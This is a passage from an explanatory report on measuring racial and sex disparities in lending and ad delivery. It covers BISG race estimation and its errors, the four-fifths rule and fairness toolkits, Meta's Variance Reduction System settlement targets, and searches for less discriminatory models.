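Suppose that 60% of the people with an applicant's surname are White and 40% are Black, ignoring other groups. Her neighborhood has 0.01% of the country's White people and 0.04% of its Black people. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.01% = 0.006% for White and 0.4 × 0.04% = 0.016% for Black. Dividing each by their total, 0.022%, gives a 27% probability that she is White and a 73% probability that she is Black.

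The neighborhood can have this effect even if most of its residents are White. In a country of 200 million White people and 40 million Black people, close to the US figures, it would have 20,000 White residents and 16,000 Black ones. Living there is still evidence that a person is Black, because the neighborhood holds four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population.

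If the applicant moves to a neighborhood where the two shares are reversed, the same calculation gives an 86% probability that she is White. This is why BISG tends to be wrong about Black people who live in mostly White areas.

The formula also assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within a racial group. Xin and colleagues point out that relatives who share a surname often live near each other. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that such patterns bias the estimates for minority subpopulations, and that the errors within a subpopulation tend to run in the same direction, so they don't cancel out.

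### How often the estimates are wrong

Some southern states record the race that voters report when they register, which lets researchers check BISG against real answers. Using a version that also includes first names, Xin and colleagues gave each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters the most likely label. It was correct for 91% of White voters but only 65% of Black voters, and it labeled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, or 32%, as White.

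Black and White Americans share many surnames, largely as a legacy of slavery, so a surname often does little to tell them apart. Surnames are more informative for Hispanic and Asian people. When a tool in *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) used only surnames, it labeled 82.0% of Black voters as White.

The census data cause other errors. The Census Bureau publishes surname figures only for names that appear at least 100 times, so BISG relies on the address alone for anyone with a rarer name. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that many minority surnames are missing for this reason and that the census often undercounts minority groups. BISG also reportedly works less well for younger people, which was a concern for LinkedIn when it considered the method in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*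 (2024).

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, tested a neural network that reads names letter by letter on 981,288 voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. It labeled 17.8% of non-White voters as White, against 28.0% for BISG. The researchers work for the company that built the model, and they have retracted an earlier comparison that favored it more, which put BISG's error at 41.8%. General-purpose language models would be hard to use instead. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Haiku gave no label to 75.0% of Black voters and 67.5% of White voters, but left only 18.2% of Hispanic voters unlabeled. Counting only the labeled voters would therefore greatly overstate the Hispanic share.

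Voters in three southern states are not the same population as loan applicants nationwide, so a lender's own error rates could be quite different. Outside mortgages, the lender has no good way to measure them.

### What the errors do to a measured disparity

A fair lending team needs approval rates for each racial group and doesn't need to know any one person's race. Mistakes about individuals' race can still distort those rates, because they generally don't average out.

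Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) prove in *ℓBISG* that labeling each person with their most likely race shrinks the measured gap, as long as names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. With two groups in one area, the gap shrinks by a fraction equal to the share of people labeled Black who are White plus the share of people labeled White who are Black. Among only the Black and White people in the North Carolina data, these shares are about 23% and 11%, so the gap would shrink by about a third.

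These error rates can make a model's disparities look smaller than they are. If a lender approves 70% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the true gap is 25 points and the adverse impact ratio is 0.64. With these error rates, the lender would measure a gap of about 17 points and a ratio of 0.75, because each labeled group includes some members of the other.

The errors can also inflate a gap. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. Mixing the groups would by itself have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap by estimated race was $3.42. Location affects both the premium and the guess about race. White people whom the method labels Black tend to live where many Black people live, and if premiums are higher there,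 these mistakes raise the average for the "Black" group. With controls for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap was still too high, at $2.27 instead of $1.74. The premiums were standardized and could vary only with place, age and sex, so the design probably overstates the effect location would have with real customers.

In small-business lending, by contrast, BISG understated the racial gap in approvals. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) studied applications from about 12,000 business owners on an online loan marketplace. They had no self-reported race for these applicants, so they trained a model to classify race from the owners' LinkedIn photographs and checked its output by hand. The approval gap between Black and other applicants was 2.3 percentage points when race was assigned from photographs and 1.3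 when it was assigned by BISG. On a separate set of pandemic relief loans, where borrowers had reported their race, the photograph classifications matched the reports much better than BISG did.

Greenwald and colleagues suggest that lenders may have contributed to the discrepancy. A lender that knows its regulator uses BISG can look better by approving more people with high estimated probabilities of being Black, some of whom are not Black. This does not narrow the gap between Black and other applicants who have the same estimate. BISG understated the gap more for banks than for lightly regulated online lenders, as this theory predicts, but the researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of lender differ in other ways. BISG also made so many errors about Black borrowers that it would probably have understated the gap by a large amount even if no lender had changed its approvals in response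 to it.

Mortgage studies that compare BISG with reported race have found both overestimates and underestimates, so a lender that has only BISG can't apply a standard correction to its results.

### Using the probabilities instead of labels

Part of the problem comes from turning a probability into a label. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, describe the methods they see most often in practice. If an applicant has a 73% probability of being Black, a lender that uses the most likely race counts her as Black, while one that requires 80% certainty drops her from the analysis. A third method, weighting, counts her as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a White one.

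Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each race gives more accurate counts than assigning everyone their likeliest race. Among Florida voters, Chasalow and colleagues found that assigning the likeliest race overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4. But weighting can hide discrimination. Suppose two applicants have the same surname and live in the same area, and each is equally likely to be Black or White. The lender approves the White applicant and rejects the Black one. Weighting credits each group with half of the approval and half of the rejection, so both appear to have a 50% approval rate. The method works only if race makes no difference to approval among people with the same surname and area, which is usually what the lender wants to find out.

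Regression avoids this by estimating how approval rates change with the probability. If a lender approves 65% of applicants who are 20% likely to be Black, and 50% of those who are 80% likely, a straight line through the two points gives estimated approval rates of 70% for White applicants and 45% for Black applicants. These estimates are correct if, among people of the same race, approval doesn't depend on surname or address. The assumption is weaker for address, because people in richer areas are more likely to get loans whatever their race.

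*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) presents BIRDiE, a method that accounts for place and assumes only that surname is unrelated to the outcome among otherwise similar people of the same race. That assumption is plausible for a model that never uses names, but less so where a loan officer might react to them. Fisher and colleagues, who work for a vendor called Stratyfy, instead drop the address and adjust the surname probabilities for income. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, this combination reduced the typical error in the Black–White adverse impact ratio to 2.2 percentage points, from 10.6 with ordinary BISG and weighting. The larger error could easily put a lender on the wrong side of the four-fifths rule.

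### Why lenders do not simply ask

Applicants' own answers would avoid most of these problems, and the self-test exception lets lenders ask for them. Yet Black and colleagues found that lenders generally have no self-reported race data outside mortgage lending. They argue that regulators' acceptance of BISG has created a "perverse incentive" not to collect it.

Lenders can use BISG to estimate applicants' race from the names and addresses they already have. Asking applicants directly means adding a question to the loan form that they may find suspicious, even if the lender explains it carefully. Some won't answer, and those who do may not be typical. The law also requires lenders that collect demographic data to test for discrimination, which Black and colleagues think may make lenders more reluctant to ask. Regulators have accepted BISG estimates, so lenders may have little reason to collect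 better data.

A lender could also find that its real disparity is larger than estimated. There is no direct evidence that lenders avoid asking applicants their race for this reason, but Greenwald and colleagues' results suggest that some would have reason to. In their simulation, judging lenders by actual race instead of BISG increased lending to Black borrowers. It also moved loans toward richer and better-educated areas, because the Black applicants whom BISG misses tend to live there, so better data would not help every disadvantaged borrower.

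The acceptance of BISG also gives people little reason to develop methods for other characteristics until regulators ask for the tests. Chasalow and colleagues show that national origin may be getting easier to infer. Their method replaces the census table with lists of typical surnames, which a language model can write, and uses where different groups live to correct errors in the lists. The correction is essential because a list of Asian surnames will include Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The method worked well for Chinese and Japanese people in the 1900 census and for religious sects in Lebanon, but no comparable approach exists for disability.

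Missing data about protected groups affect enforcement of the law as well as compliance. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviews 15 US legal actions over algorithms and lists such missing data among five problems that researchers could help with. A plaintiff who challenges an estimate of group membership based on names and addresses may have no better data to offer.

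### Many groups at once

Even a lender with perfect data would have to decide which groups to compare. Academic papers on fairness often compare two or four groups. An engineer told Black and colleagues that fair lending work covers a "2 by 7 matrix", presumably two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, or 14 combinations.

Testing race and sex separately can miss a disparity that appears only when the two are combined. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants each from White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and approves 50, 70, 70 and 50 of them, respectively. The approval rate is 60% for men, women, White applicants and Black applicants. Neither test shows a disparity, even though the approval rate for Black women is 20 percentage points lower than for Black men or White women.

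Testing every combination of protected traits divides applicants into groups that quickly become small. If a lender approves 20 of 40 Native American women, the approval rate is 50%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. With 4,000 applicants and the same approval rate, the range would be about 48% to 52%. A small lender may never have enough applicants in some groups to detect even a serious disparity.

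BISG makes this worse because it is least reliable for the smallest groups. In the North Carolina data, the method correctly identified only 13% of the voters in the "other" category, which covers everyone who is not White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Most of the people it put in that category did not belong there. Estimating sex from first names adds a second source of error to each combination. The broad categories also hide differences within them. A lender might treat applicants of Japanese and Cambodian descent very differently but see only one average for Asian applicants.

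A change that helps one group can hurt another. Suppose a model's adverse impact ratio is 0.72 for Black applicants and 0.84 for Hispanic applicants. The lender removes one input, and the ratios become 0.82 and 0.76. The model now meets the four-fifths threshold for Black applicants but fails it for Hispanic applicants. Two engineers described this difficulty to Black and colleagues, and one participant in the study called it the "train-crash" problem. Each added group gives the lender another way to fail, and the statutes do not rank the groups. Computer scientists have studied the problem extensively in theory, but Black and colleagues found that this work had not produced tools practitioners could readily use.

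Lenders that test only for race and sex will notice when a change helps one racial group and hurts another, but not when it hurts a group they don't measure. For example, removing the length of an applicant's credit history could help recent immigrants and hurt older people who have repaid loans for decades. A lender that never tests for age would see only the improvement.

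## How disparate impact becomes a number

After sorting its applicants into groups, a firm must decide how large a difference in outcomes matters. The main statutes give no figure. Most people who want one use a ratio of 0.8 between two groups' selection rates, which federal agencies chose in 1978 as a rough guide to which hiring tests deserved a closer look. Computer scientists later made it the definition of disparate impact, and developers built it into software for products unrelated to hiring.

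### The rule and its exceptions

The number comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), and other agencies adopted them to explain how they would judge hiring and promotion tests, and the government now plans to rescind them. The four-fifths rule compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often:

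adverse impact ratio of group *g* = selection rate of *g* ÷ highest selection rate of any group

The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a ratio above 0.8 that way.

The same paragraph of the guidelines lists exceptions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged members of a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting program brought in an unusual pool of candidates. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at how the same test worked elsewhere. If an employer keeps no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact when the job has too few members of a group.

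The four-fifths rule covers race, sex and ethnicity, but not age or disability. An employer may keep using a test that has an adverse impact after validating it, which means producing evidence that the test relates to the job. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements apply to selection tools that use AI. Chien and colleagues quote the agency as calling the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

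### Small numbers, large numbers and repeated stages

Suppose an employer selects 10 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.6, well below the four-fifths threshold. But with so few applicants, this ratio is weak evidence of disparate impact. A test of statistical significance calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. By convention, the difference is significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time.

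Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small groups, calculates how likely a result this lopsided would be if the employer had drawn 13 of the 30 names from a hat. Women would get three places or fewer in 26% of such draws. Including draws at least as lopsided in the women's favor raises the figure to 44%, well above 5%. An employer that chose at random would therefore fail the four-fifths rule, for one sex or the other, 44% of the time.

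Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, found the same weakness in simulations. The rule often signaled adverse impact when the underlying groups did not differ.

The opposite problem arises with large numbers. Suppose a company screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women and selects 50% of the men and 45% of the women. The ratio is 0.9, which passes comfortably. For groups this large, the usual test divides the difference in selection rates by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference:

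*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *s* is the overall rate, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. The result is about 7.1, above the 1.96 threshold for significance at the 5% level. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred billion tries. The company selected 500 fewer women than it would have at the men's rate, so an agency could reasonably call the gap practically significant too.

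Significance depends on the size of the groups. With 100 men and 100 women, the same rates of 50% and 45% give a *z* of only 0.7. The gap becomes significant at around 770 people in each group. A lender with a million applicants in each group could detect a gap of less than a fifth of a percentage point. At that size, almost any real disparity would be significant, so the test mainly confirms that a gap exists, and the ratio is a better guide to whether the gap matters.

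Ratios also compound when an employer selects people in stages. Suppose a résumé screen passes 60% of group A and 51% of group B, and interviewers then choose 50% of the remaining candidates from group A and 42.5% of those from group B. The ratio at each stage is 0.85. Overall, the employer hires 30% of group A and about 21.7% of group B, a ratio of 0.72. The company that sold the screening software and the company that scored the interviews can each correctly report passing the four-fifths rule, even though the employer's overall process fails it.

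The guidelines start with the selection ratio for the whole process, known as the "bottom line". If that ratio indicates adverse impact, the employer should examine each stage. If it does not, the agencies usually won't ask about individual stages, even if one has a ratio of 0.7 that a later stage offsets. Employees can still sue over a single stage, however. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let Black employees sue over a written test they had failed, although the employer's final promotions favored Black candidates.

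Different companies can also run different stages. Chien and colleagues call this problem "cascading algorithmic bias" and give the example of SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants. Massachusetts renters sued it partly because its score relied on credit scores, which tend to be lower for Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scored people with housing vouchers.

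### From a rule of thumb to a definition

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues turned the rule into something a computer could check in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). By their definition, a dataset has disparate impact if

Pr(*C* = YES | *X* = 0) ÷ Pr(*C* = YES | *X* = 1) ≤ 0.8

where *C* is the decision, *X* = 1 marks the majority group, and *X* = 0 marks the minority. This looks like the 1978 rule, but Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, list what changed along the way. Evidence that certain agencies would generally consider became a definition. Hiring and promotion became any decision with a good and a bad outcome. Several racial and ethnic groups became two, and the group with the highest selection rate became the majority group.

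Using the majority as the comparison group, instead of the group with the highest selection rate, can reverse the result. Suppose an employer selects 50% of White candidates, who are the majority, and 70% of Asian candidates. Feldman's ratio is 1.4, so there is no disparate impact by that measure. Under the guidelines, the ratio for White candidates is 0.71, which is evidence of adverse impact against them, and Title VII protects them too. Feldman's formula also omits the guidelines' exceptions for small samples and discouraged applicants, so sample size doesn't affect its result.

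A finished model is easy to check against this ratio, but it is harder to train one to satisfy it. Selection rates jump each time an applicant crosses the threshold, while training works best with quantities that change smoothly. Zafar, Valera and colleagues therefore used a substitute in *Fairness Constraints* (2017). Their method searches for the weights *w* that

minimize *L(w)* subject to |(1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*) *d*(*x*ᵢ)| ≤ *c*

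where *L(w)* is the model's average error, *N* is the number of people, *z*ᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on person *i*'s group, and *z̄* is the average of those values. The term *d*(*x*ᵢ) is the person's distance from the decision boundary, positive for people the model selects and negative for people it rejects. The developer chooses *c*, and a smaller *c* means a stricter constraint.

With two groups, the sum is a multiple of the gap between their average distances, so the constraint keeps those averages close, but it doesn't guarantee similar selection rates. If four people in the first group have distances of 2, 2, −1 and −1, and four in the second have 5, −1, −1 and −1, both averages are 0.5 and the constraint is satisfied. But the model selects two people from the first group and one from the second, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.5. A developer who wants a ratio of 0.8 has to adjust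 *c*, retrain the model and check the ratio again.

Developers then added the ratio to fairness toolkits, which are free software packages for testing models. Watkins and colleagues counted more than 600,000 downloads of the main ones by February 2022, though downloads are a poor measure of how many people used them. IBM's AI Fairness 360 calls the measure the "disparate impact ratio", and one of its tutorials applies the threshold to data on medical spending. The README for Audit-AI, from the hiring company pymetrics, describes 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas, another toolkit, accepts any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, so that either group's rate can be the numerator. It also applies this range to false positive rates, although the 1978 rule covered only selection rates.

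Microsoft's Fairlearn, the most downloaded toolkit in the survey, labels the measure "selection rate ratio" and provides no suggested threshold. But Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, didn't find one, and took 0.8 from IBM's toolkit instead.

### Whether the ratio misstates the law

Watkins and colleagues object most strongly to the name "disparate impact," which can mean a body of law, a court's finding that someone has broken that law, or a ratio that software prints. An engineer who reads that a model has "no disparate impact" may reasonably but wrongly believe that the model is lawful. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, similarly point out that showing unequal outcomes is only the first of the three steps in a disparate impact case.

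Passing or failing the four-fifths rule therefore doesn't determine whether a model is lawful. The hypothetical lender's perfect model fails the rule but would be easy to justify. A lender whose model passes with a ratio of 0.85 could still lose a case if the gap is statistically significant and the lender refused to adopt an equally good model with a smaller gap.

Even the first step takes more judgment than the formula suggests. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women who want to be firefighters in Brooklyn. An analyst could compare the women in the fire service there with the women in Brooklyn or in all of New York City. Plaintiffs have lost cases because they chose too broad a population. A toolkit uses whoever is in the dataset. If a lender's reputation keeps Black customers from applying, those customers are missing from the data, and the lender's ratio could still look excellent.

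Watkins and colleagues go too far when they call the four-fifths ratio irrelevant to a legal finding. Chien and colleagues report that courts typically rely on both the four-fifths rule and significance tests, and generally want evidence that a disparity is practically significant and that the challenged practice caused it. The ratio is one way to show practical significance. Chien and colleagues also show how easy it is to confuse the rule with the law. They write that the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in *Griggs*, but the Court decided that case seven years before the rule existed.

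The case for the ratio is that engineers need a target they can check. A lender that trains a thousand candidate models can't get a court ruling on each one, and without an agreed measure its staff can choose whichever measure makes the model they already prefer look good. People at lenders told Black and colleagues that regulators had given them no metric, and some were eager for an official number. One lawyer complained that there was still no "concrete, crispy" guidance, while an engineer said that any reasonable test would do.

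Xiang and Raji partly agree, arguing that developers have a reason to adopt a bias measure only if judges or agencies would accept it as evidence. Watkins and colleagues even suggest a better formula, which compares every group with the one selected most often and reports the lowest ratio. Their formula is very close to the 1978 rule, which suggests that much of the damage came from copying the rule carelessly.

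This reply justifies using the ratio to decide which models need a closer look, but not training a model until the ratio reaches 0.81 and then stopping. That model might still have a disparity that the lender could easily remove, and the law doesn't exempt firms that pass the 0.8 threshold. If a team trains every model to pass, the threshold also no longer helps it identify which models need a closer look.

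### How other fairness metrics compare with the doctrine

Computer scientists have proposed many other definitions of fairness, most of them variations on three ideas. Selection-rate parity requires the model to select the same share of each group. Equalized odds, from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), requires each group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in every group; for example, 80% of the people who score 80 in each group repay their loans.

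| Metric | What must be equal across groups | Closest question in a disparate impact case |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | Pr(selected) | Does the practice affect the groups differently? |
| Equalized odds | Pr(selected), separately among people who would repay and people who would default | Do differences in repayment explain the disparity? |
| Calibration | Pr(repays), among people with the same score | Does the score predict what the lender needs to know? |

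Selection-rate parity best matches the first step of a disparate-impact case, where the plaintiff shows a disparity. It is far too strict as a complete definition of fairness because it doesn't allow the defendant to justify that disparity.

Equalized odds resembles the next argument, over whether the business has a good reason for the disparity. The hypothetical lender would fail this test because it turns away a larger share of the good borrowers in group B than in group A. But equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which are harder to connect to the law. The lender approves 30% of future defaulters in group A and 15% in group B, so equalized odds could require it to approve more people in group B who will default. No court has a reason to want that, and the loans would also hurt the borrowers. Requiring only equal true positive rates is a more natural legal benchmark.

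Equalized odds relies on a record of who really was a good borrower or employee. If that record consists of ratings by biased supervisors, a hiring model could satisfy the metric by accurately reproducing their bias.

Calibration is the fairness metric closest to the firm's justification for a disparity. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer can validate a test by showing that it predicts important elements of job performance. Calibration more specifically requires predictions to be equally accurate for each group at every score. One lender's lawyer described a cruder version to Black and colleagues, in which the lender compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate. If the model did not widen the historical gap between groups, the lender considered the fair lending risk low and the disparity justified.

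A very bad model can pass that test. In the hypothetical, 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. Suppose a model uses only group membership, giving everyone in group A a score of 80 and everyone in group B a score of 60. It is perfectly calibrated because its predicted default rates match history exactly. With a threshold of 80, the lender approves all of group A and rejects all of group B, including 600 people who would have repaid. Using race this openly would be disparate treatment, but a model that relied on neighborhood could do much the same thing less visibly. Calibration therefore does little to show whether another model could find those 600 borrowers, which a plaintiff may ask.

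Firms generally can't satisfy every metric at once. Suppose the lender achieves equalized odds by approving 80% of the good borrowers and 30% of the future defaulters in both groups. In group B, that means 480 good loans and 120 bad ones. The adverse impact ratio rises to 0.86, but only 80% of the approved borrowers in group B repay, against 91% in group A. A lender that wants approval to indicate the same level of risk in both groups will object. Mathematicians have proved that such conflicts are unavoidable when groups repay at different rates and the model is imperfect. Under disparate impact doctrine, courts avoid the conflict by considering questions in order and letting the two sides argue over each answer, which is hard to do inside a training algorithm.

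### What lenders measure

The people Black and colleagues interviewed named three measures that lenders use to test for disparate impact: adverse impact ratios, standardized mean differences and marginal effects. A standardized mean difference compares average scores instead of decisions:

standardized mean difference = (average score of A − average score of B) ÷ standard deviation of scores

The standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If the averages are 82 and 76 and the standard deviation is 12, the standardized difference is 0.5. This measure also works for outcomes other than approval or rejection, such as interest rates and credit limits, and lenders can use it before choosing an approval threshold. The constraint that Zafar and colleagues used controls nearly the same quantity.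 Both have the same weakness, since groups with similar average scores can have very different approval rates.

In its simplest form, a marginal effect is the difference between two groups' approval rates. If those rates are 70% and 45%, the marginal effect is 25 percentage points. Analysts can also estimate it with a regression, a statistical method that compares applicants who are alike in other respects, such as income and debt.

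The choice of measure can decide whether a model seems to have a problem. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the adverse impact ratio is a reassuring 0.94 and the marginal effect is 6 percentage points. If it approves 10% and 5%, the ratio is an alarming 0.5, but the marginal effect is only 5 points. A lender using the ratio might not investigate the first case, even though it rejects members of the second group four times as often. A lender that wanted a favorable result could report the ratio for products it approves easily and the marginal effect for products it rarely approves. Black and colleagues found that lenders differed in both how they defined disparate impact and how large a disparity had to be before they investigated it.

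Regression also requires choosing what to hold constant. New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card after customers complained that its credit decisions discriminated against women. According to Chien and colleagues, the regulator used regression analysis and concluded in 2021 that the lending policy would not produce a disparate impact. Holding factors constant can rule out innocent explanations for a gap. But if a plaintiff objects that a lender relies too heavily on credit scores, comparing only people with the same score removes the disparity she is complaining about. The lender would win at the first step without justifying its use of the scores.

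### A legal duty written as targets

In 2022, the US government and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to express a legal duty in numbers. Advertisers choose which users are eligible to see an ad, and Meta's algorithms then decide which of them see it. The government alleged that these algorithms violated the Fair Housing Act by relying partly on protected characteristics and skewing the audiences of housing ads by sex and race. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, and promised to build a "Variance Reduction System" to bring the audience that sees an ad closer to the audience eligible to see it.

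The system compares each group's share of the eligible audience, *E*, with its share of the ad's impressions, *D*. An impression is one display of an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

variance = ½ Σ |*E* − *D*|

where the sum runs over the groups. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and men get 40% of the impressions, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. That is the share of impressions that Meta would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. More precisely, *E* weights users by how many ads of any kind they saw in the past thirty days, so heavy users count for more. When the variance is too high, the system adjusts the bids it makes on the advertiser's behalf, which changes how often the ad wins the automated auctions for space on users' screens.

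The parties postponed setting the targets, which the Justice Department (2023) filed with the court in January 2023. Each target was the minimum share of housing ads that had to stay within a given variance, and the targets rose in stages over the year. The table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions and the results for May to August 2024. The results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

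| Share of ads that must be within the limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. The Justice Department expected court oversight to last until June 27, 2026. In July 2023, Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* reported that the reviewer had verified Meta's compliance. The company has since extended the system to ads for jobs and credit. The settlement did not require this extension, but other antidiscrimination laws cover both fields, and Meta may have wanted to avoid another lawsuit.

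The targets gave engineers a definite goal and an outsider something to verify. But in some cases they are looser than the four-fifths rule. Suppose an ad's audience is half men and half women, and men get 40% of the impressions while women get 60%. Men then see the ad at two-thirds the rate that women do. That ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule, but the variance is within the 10% limit.

The formula is even looser for small groups. Suppose Black users make up 12% of the eligible audience but receive 2% of the impressions, and the rest of their share goes to White users. The variance is again 10%, although Black users see the ad at one-sixth of the expected rate. This ad would exceed the 5% limit, but Meta can exceed that limit for 39% of ads. The complaint listed seven protected characteristics, including disability and familial status, while the targets cover only sex and estimated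 race or ethnicity. Meta estimates race with BISG, and Guidehouse found in tests on artificial data that the results were sensitive to the probability threshold Meta uses to assign someone to a group.

The variance measure also counts impressions rather than people, so it can miss differences in how many men and women see an ad. Upturn (2025), a research and advocacy group, points out that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have "zero variance". The targets weight all ads equally, so an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. Imana and colleagues note that Meta could therefore meet the targets by correcting mostly small advertisers' campaigns. Meta could also reduce variance by showing an ad to fewer men without showing it to any more women.

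Imana and colleagues tested the system by running pairs of identical real-world ads, one with the system and one without it. The system did reduce variance for housing ads, but the ads it adjusted reached fewer people and cost the advertiser more per person reached. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from totals Meta gave it for each ad and got the same results. It could not have noticed the lower reach or higher cost, because Meta gave it no information about costs and it ran no ads of its own.

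The higher cost of fairness was avoidable. When the researchers split an ad's budget, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The settlement had no target for how many people see an ad, so Meta could comply fully without looking for a method like this.

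## How the search for a less discriminatory alternative becomes a search over models

Meta's settlement did not require it to look for a better method. But under disparate impact doctrine, a firm that has justified its practice can still lose a case because it passed up a less discriminatory alternative. When the practice is a model, the alternative can be another model, which researchers call a less discriminatory algorithm. Firms can look for one by training more models and comparing them.

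### The search as an optimization

The second legal step, business justification, becomes a floor on performance, since a model that predicts default much worse does not serve the lender's need. The third step becomes a search for the smallest disparity above that floor:

choose the model *h* that minimizes *D(h)* subject to *P(h)* ≥ (1 − *t*) × *P(h₀)*

Here *h₀* is the lender's current model, *D* measures disparity, *P* measures performance, and *t* is the tolerance, the share of performance the lender will give up. Zafar and colleagues' method did the reverse, minimizing error while capping disparity. The legal version sets no cap on disparity, because the doctrine makes a firm liable for a disparity it could have avoided.

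A common measure of performance is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a lender uses model X and has trained two alternatives, Y and Z. It sets the thresholds so that each model approves the same share of all applicants.

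| Model | AUC | AUC lost, relative to X | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (current) | 0.800 | none | 0.74 |
| Y | 0.798 | 0.25% | 0.82 |
| Z | 0.770 | 3.75% | 0.91 |

With a tolerance of 0%, the lender keeps X, which fails the four-fifths rule. With 1%, any model with an AUC of at least 0.792 qualifies, so the lender switches to Y. With 5%, the minimum AUC falls to 0.760 and the lender chooses Z. The models and applicants are the same each time, so the lender's choice depends only on the tolerance.

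The result also depends on the scale. Since random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, some lenders prefer the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1 and starts at zero. On that scale the three models score 0.600, 0.596 and 0.540, so Z loses 10% and no longer qualifies at a tolerance of 5%. A rule that lets lenders give up "at most 5% of performance" therefore means little until someone also specifies the measure.

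### Who sets the tolerance

The law does not set a numerical threshold for how well an alternative must meet the business need. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's review of one lender's model, lists the phrases that agencies and courts had used for this standard: "as well", "approximately equally effective" and "equally effective". Some courts that used the last and strictest phrase added that it did not mean identical. The firm knew of no court that had applied any of these phrases to a dispute over two versions of a lending model.

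Agencies have sometimes expected lenders to give up revenue. The CFPB brought cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota for letting car dealers add a markup to customers' interest rates. In each case, it identified three less discriminatory policies, all of which would have reduced the lender's interest revenue. The housing department wrote in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it wrote that some increase in cost does not by itself rule out an alternative.

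In practice, the lender's business side decides how much performance loss to accept, and it often accepts almost none. A former regulator described several companies to Black and colleagues as "0 change", meaning that they rejected any alternative that performed worse at all. One participant said modelers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another described modelers who refused an alternative with a KS of 0.49 when their current model had 0.5. The KS (Kolmogorov-Smirnov) statistic measures how far a model separates the scores of defaulters from those of non-defaulters.

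Some lenders are more flexible. A few participants described tolerances of 1–2%, and Relman Colfax reported that some institutions set a limit such as a 5% drop in KS. Almost any of these lenders would accept Model Y, but a "0 change" firm would not.

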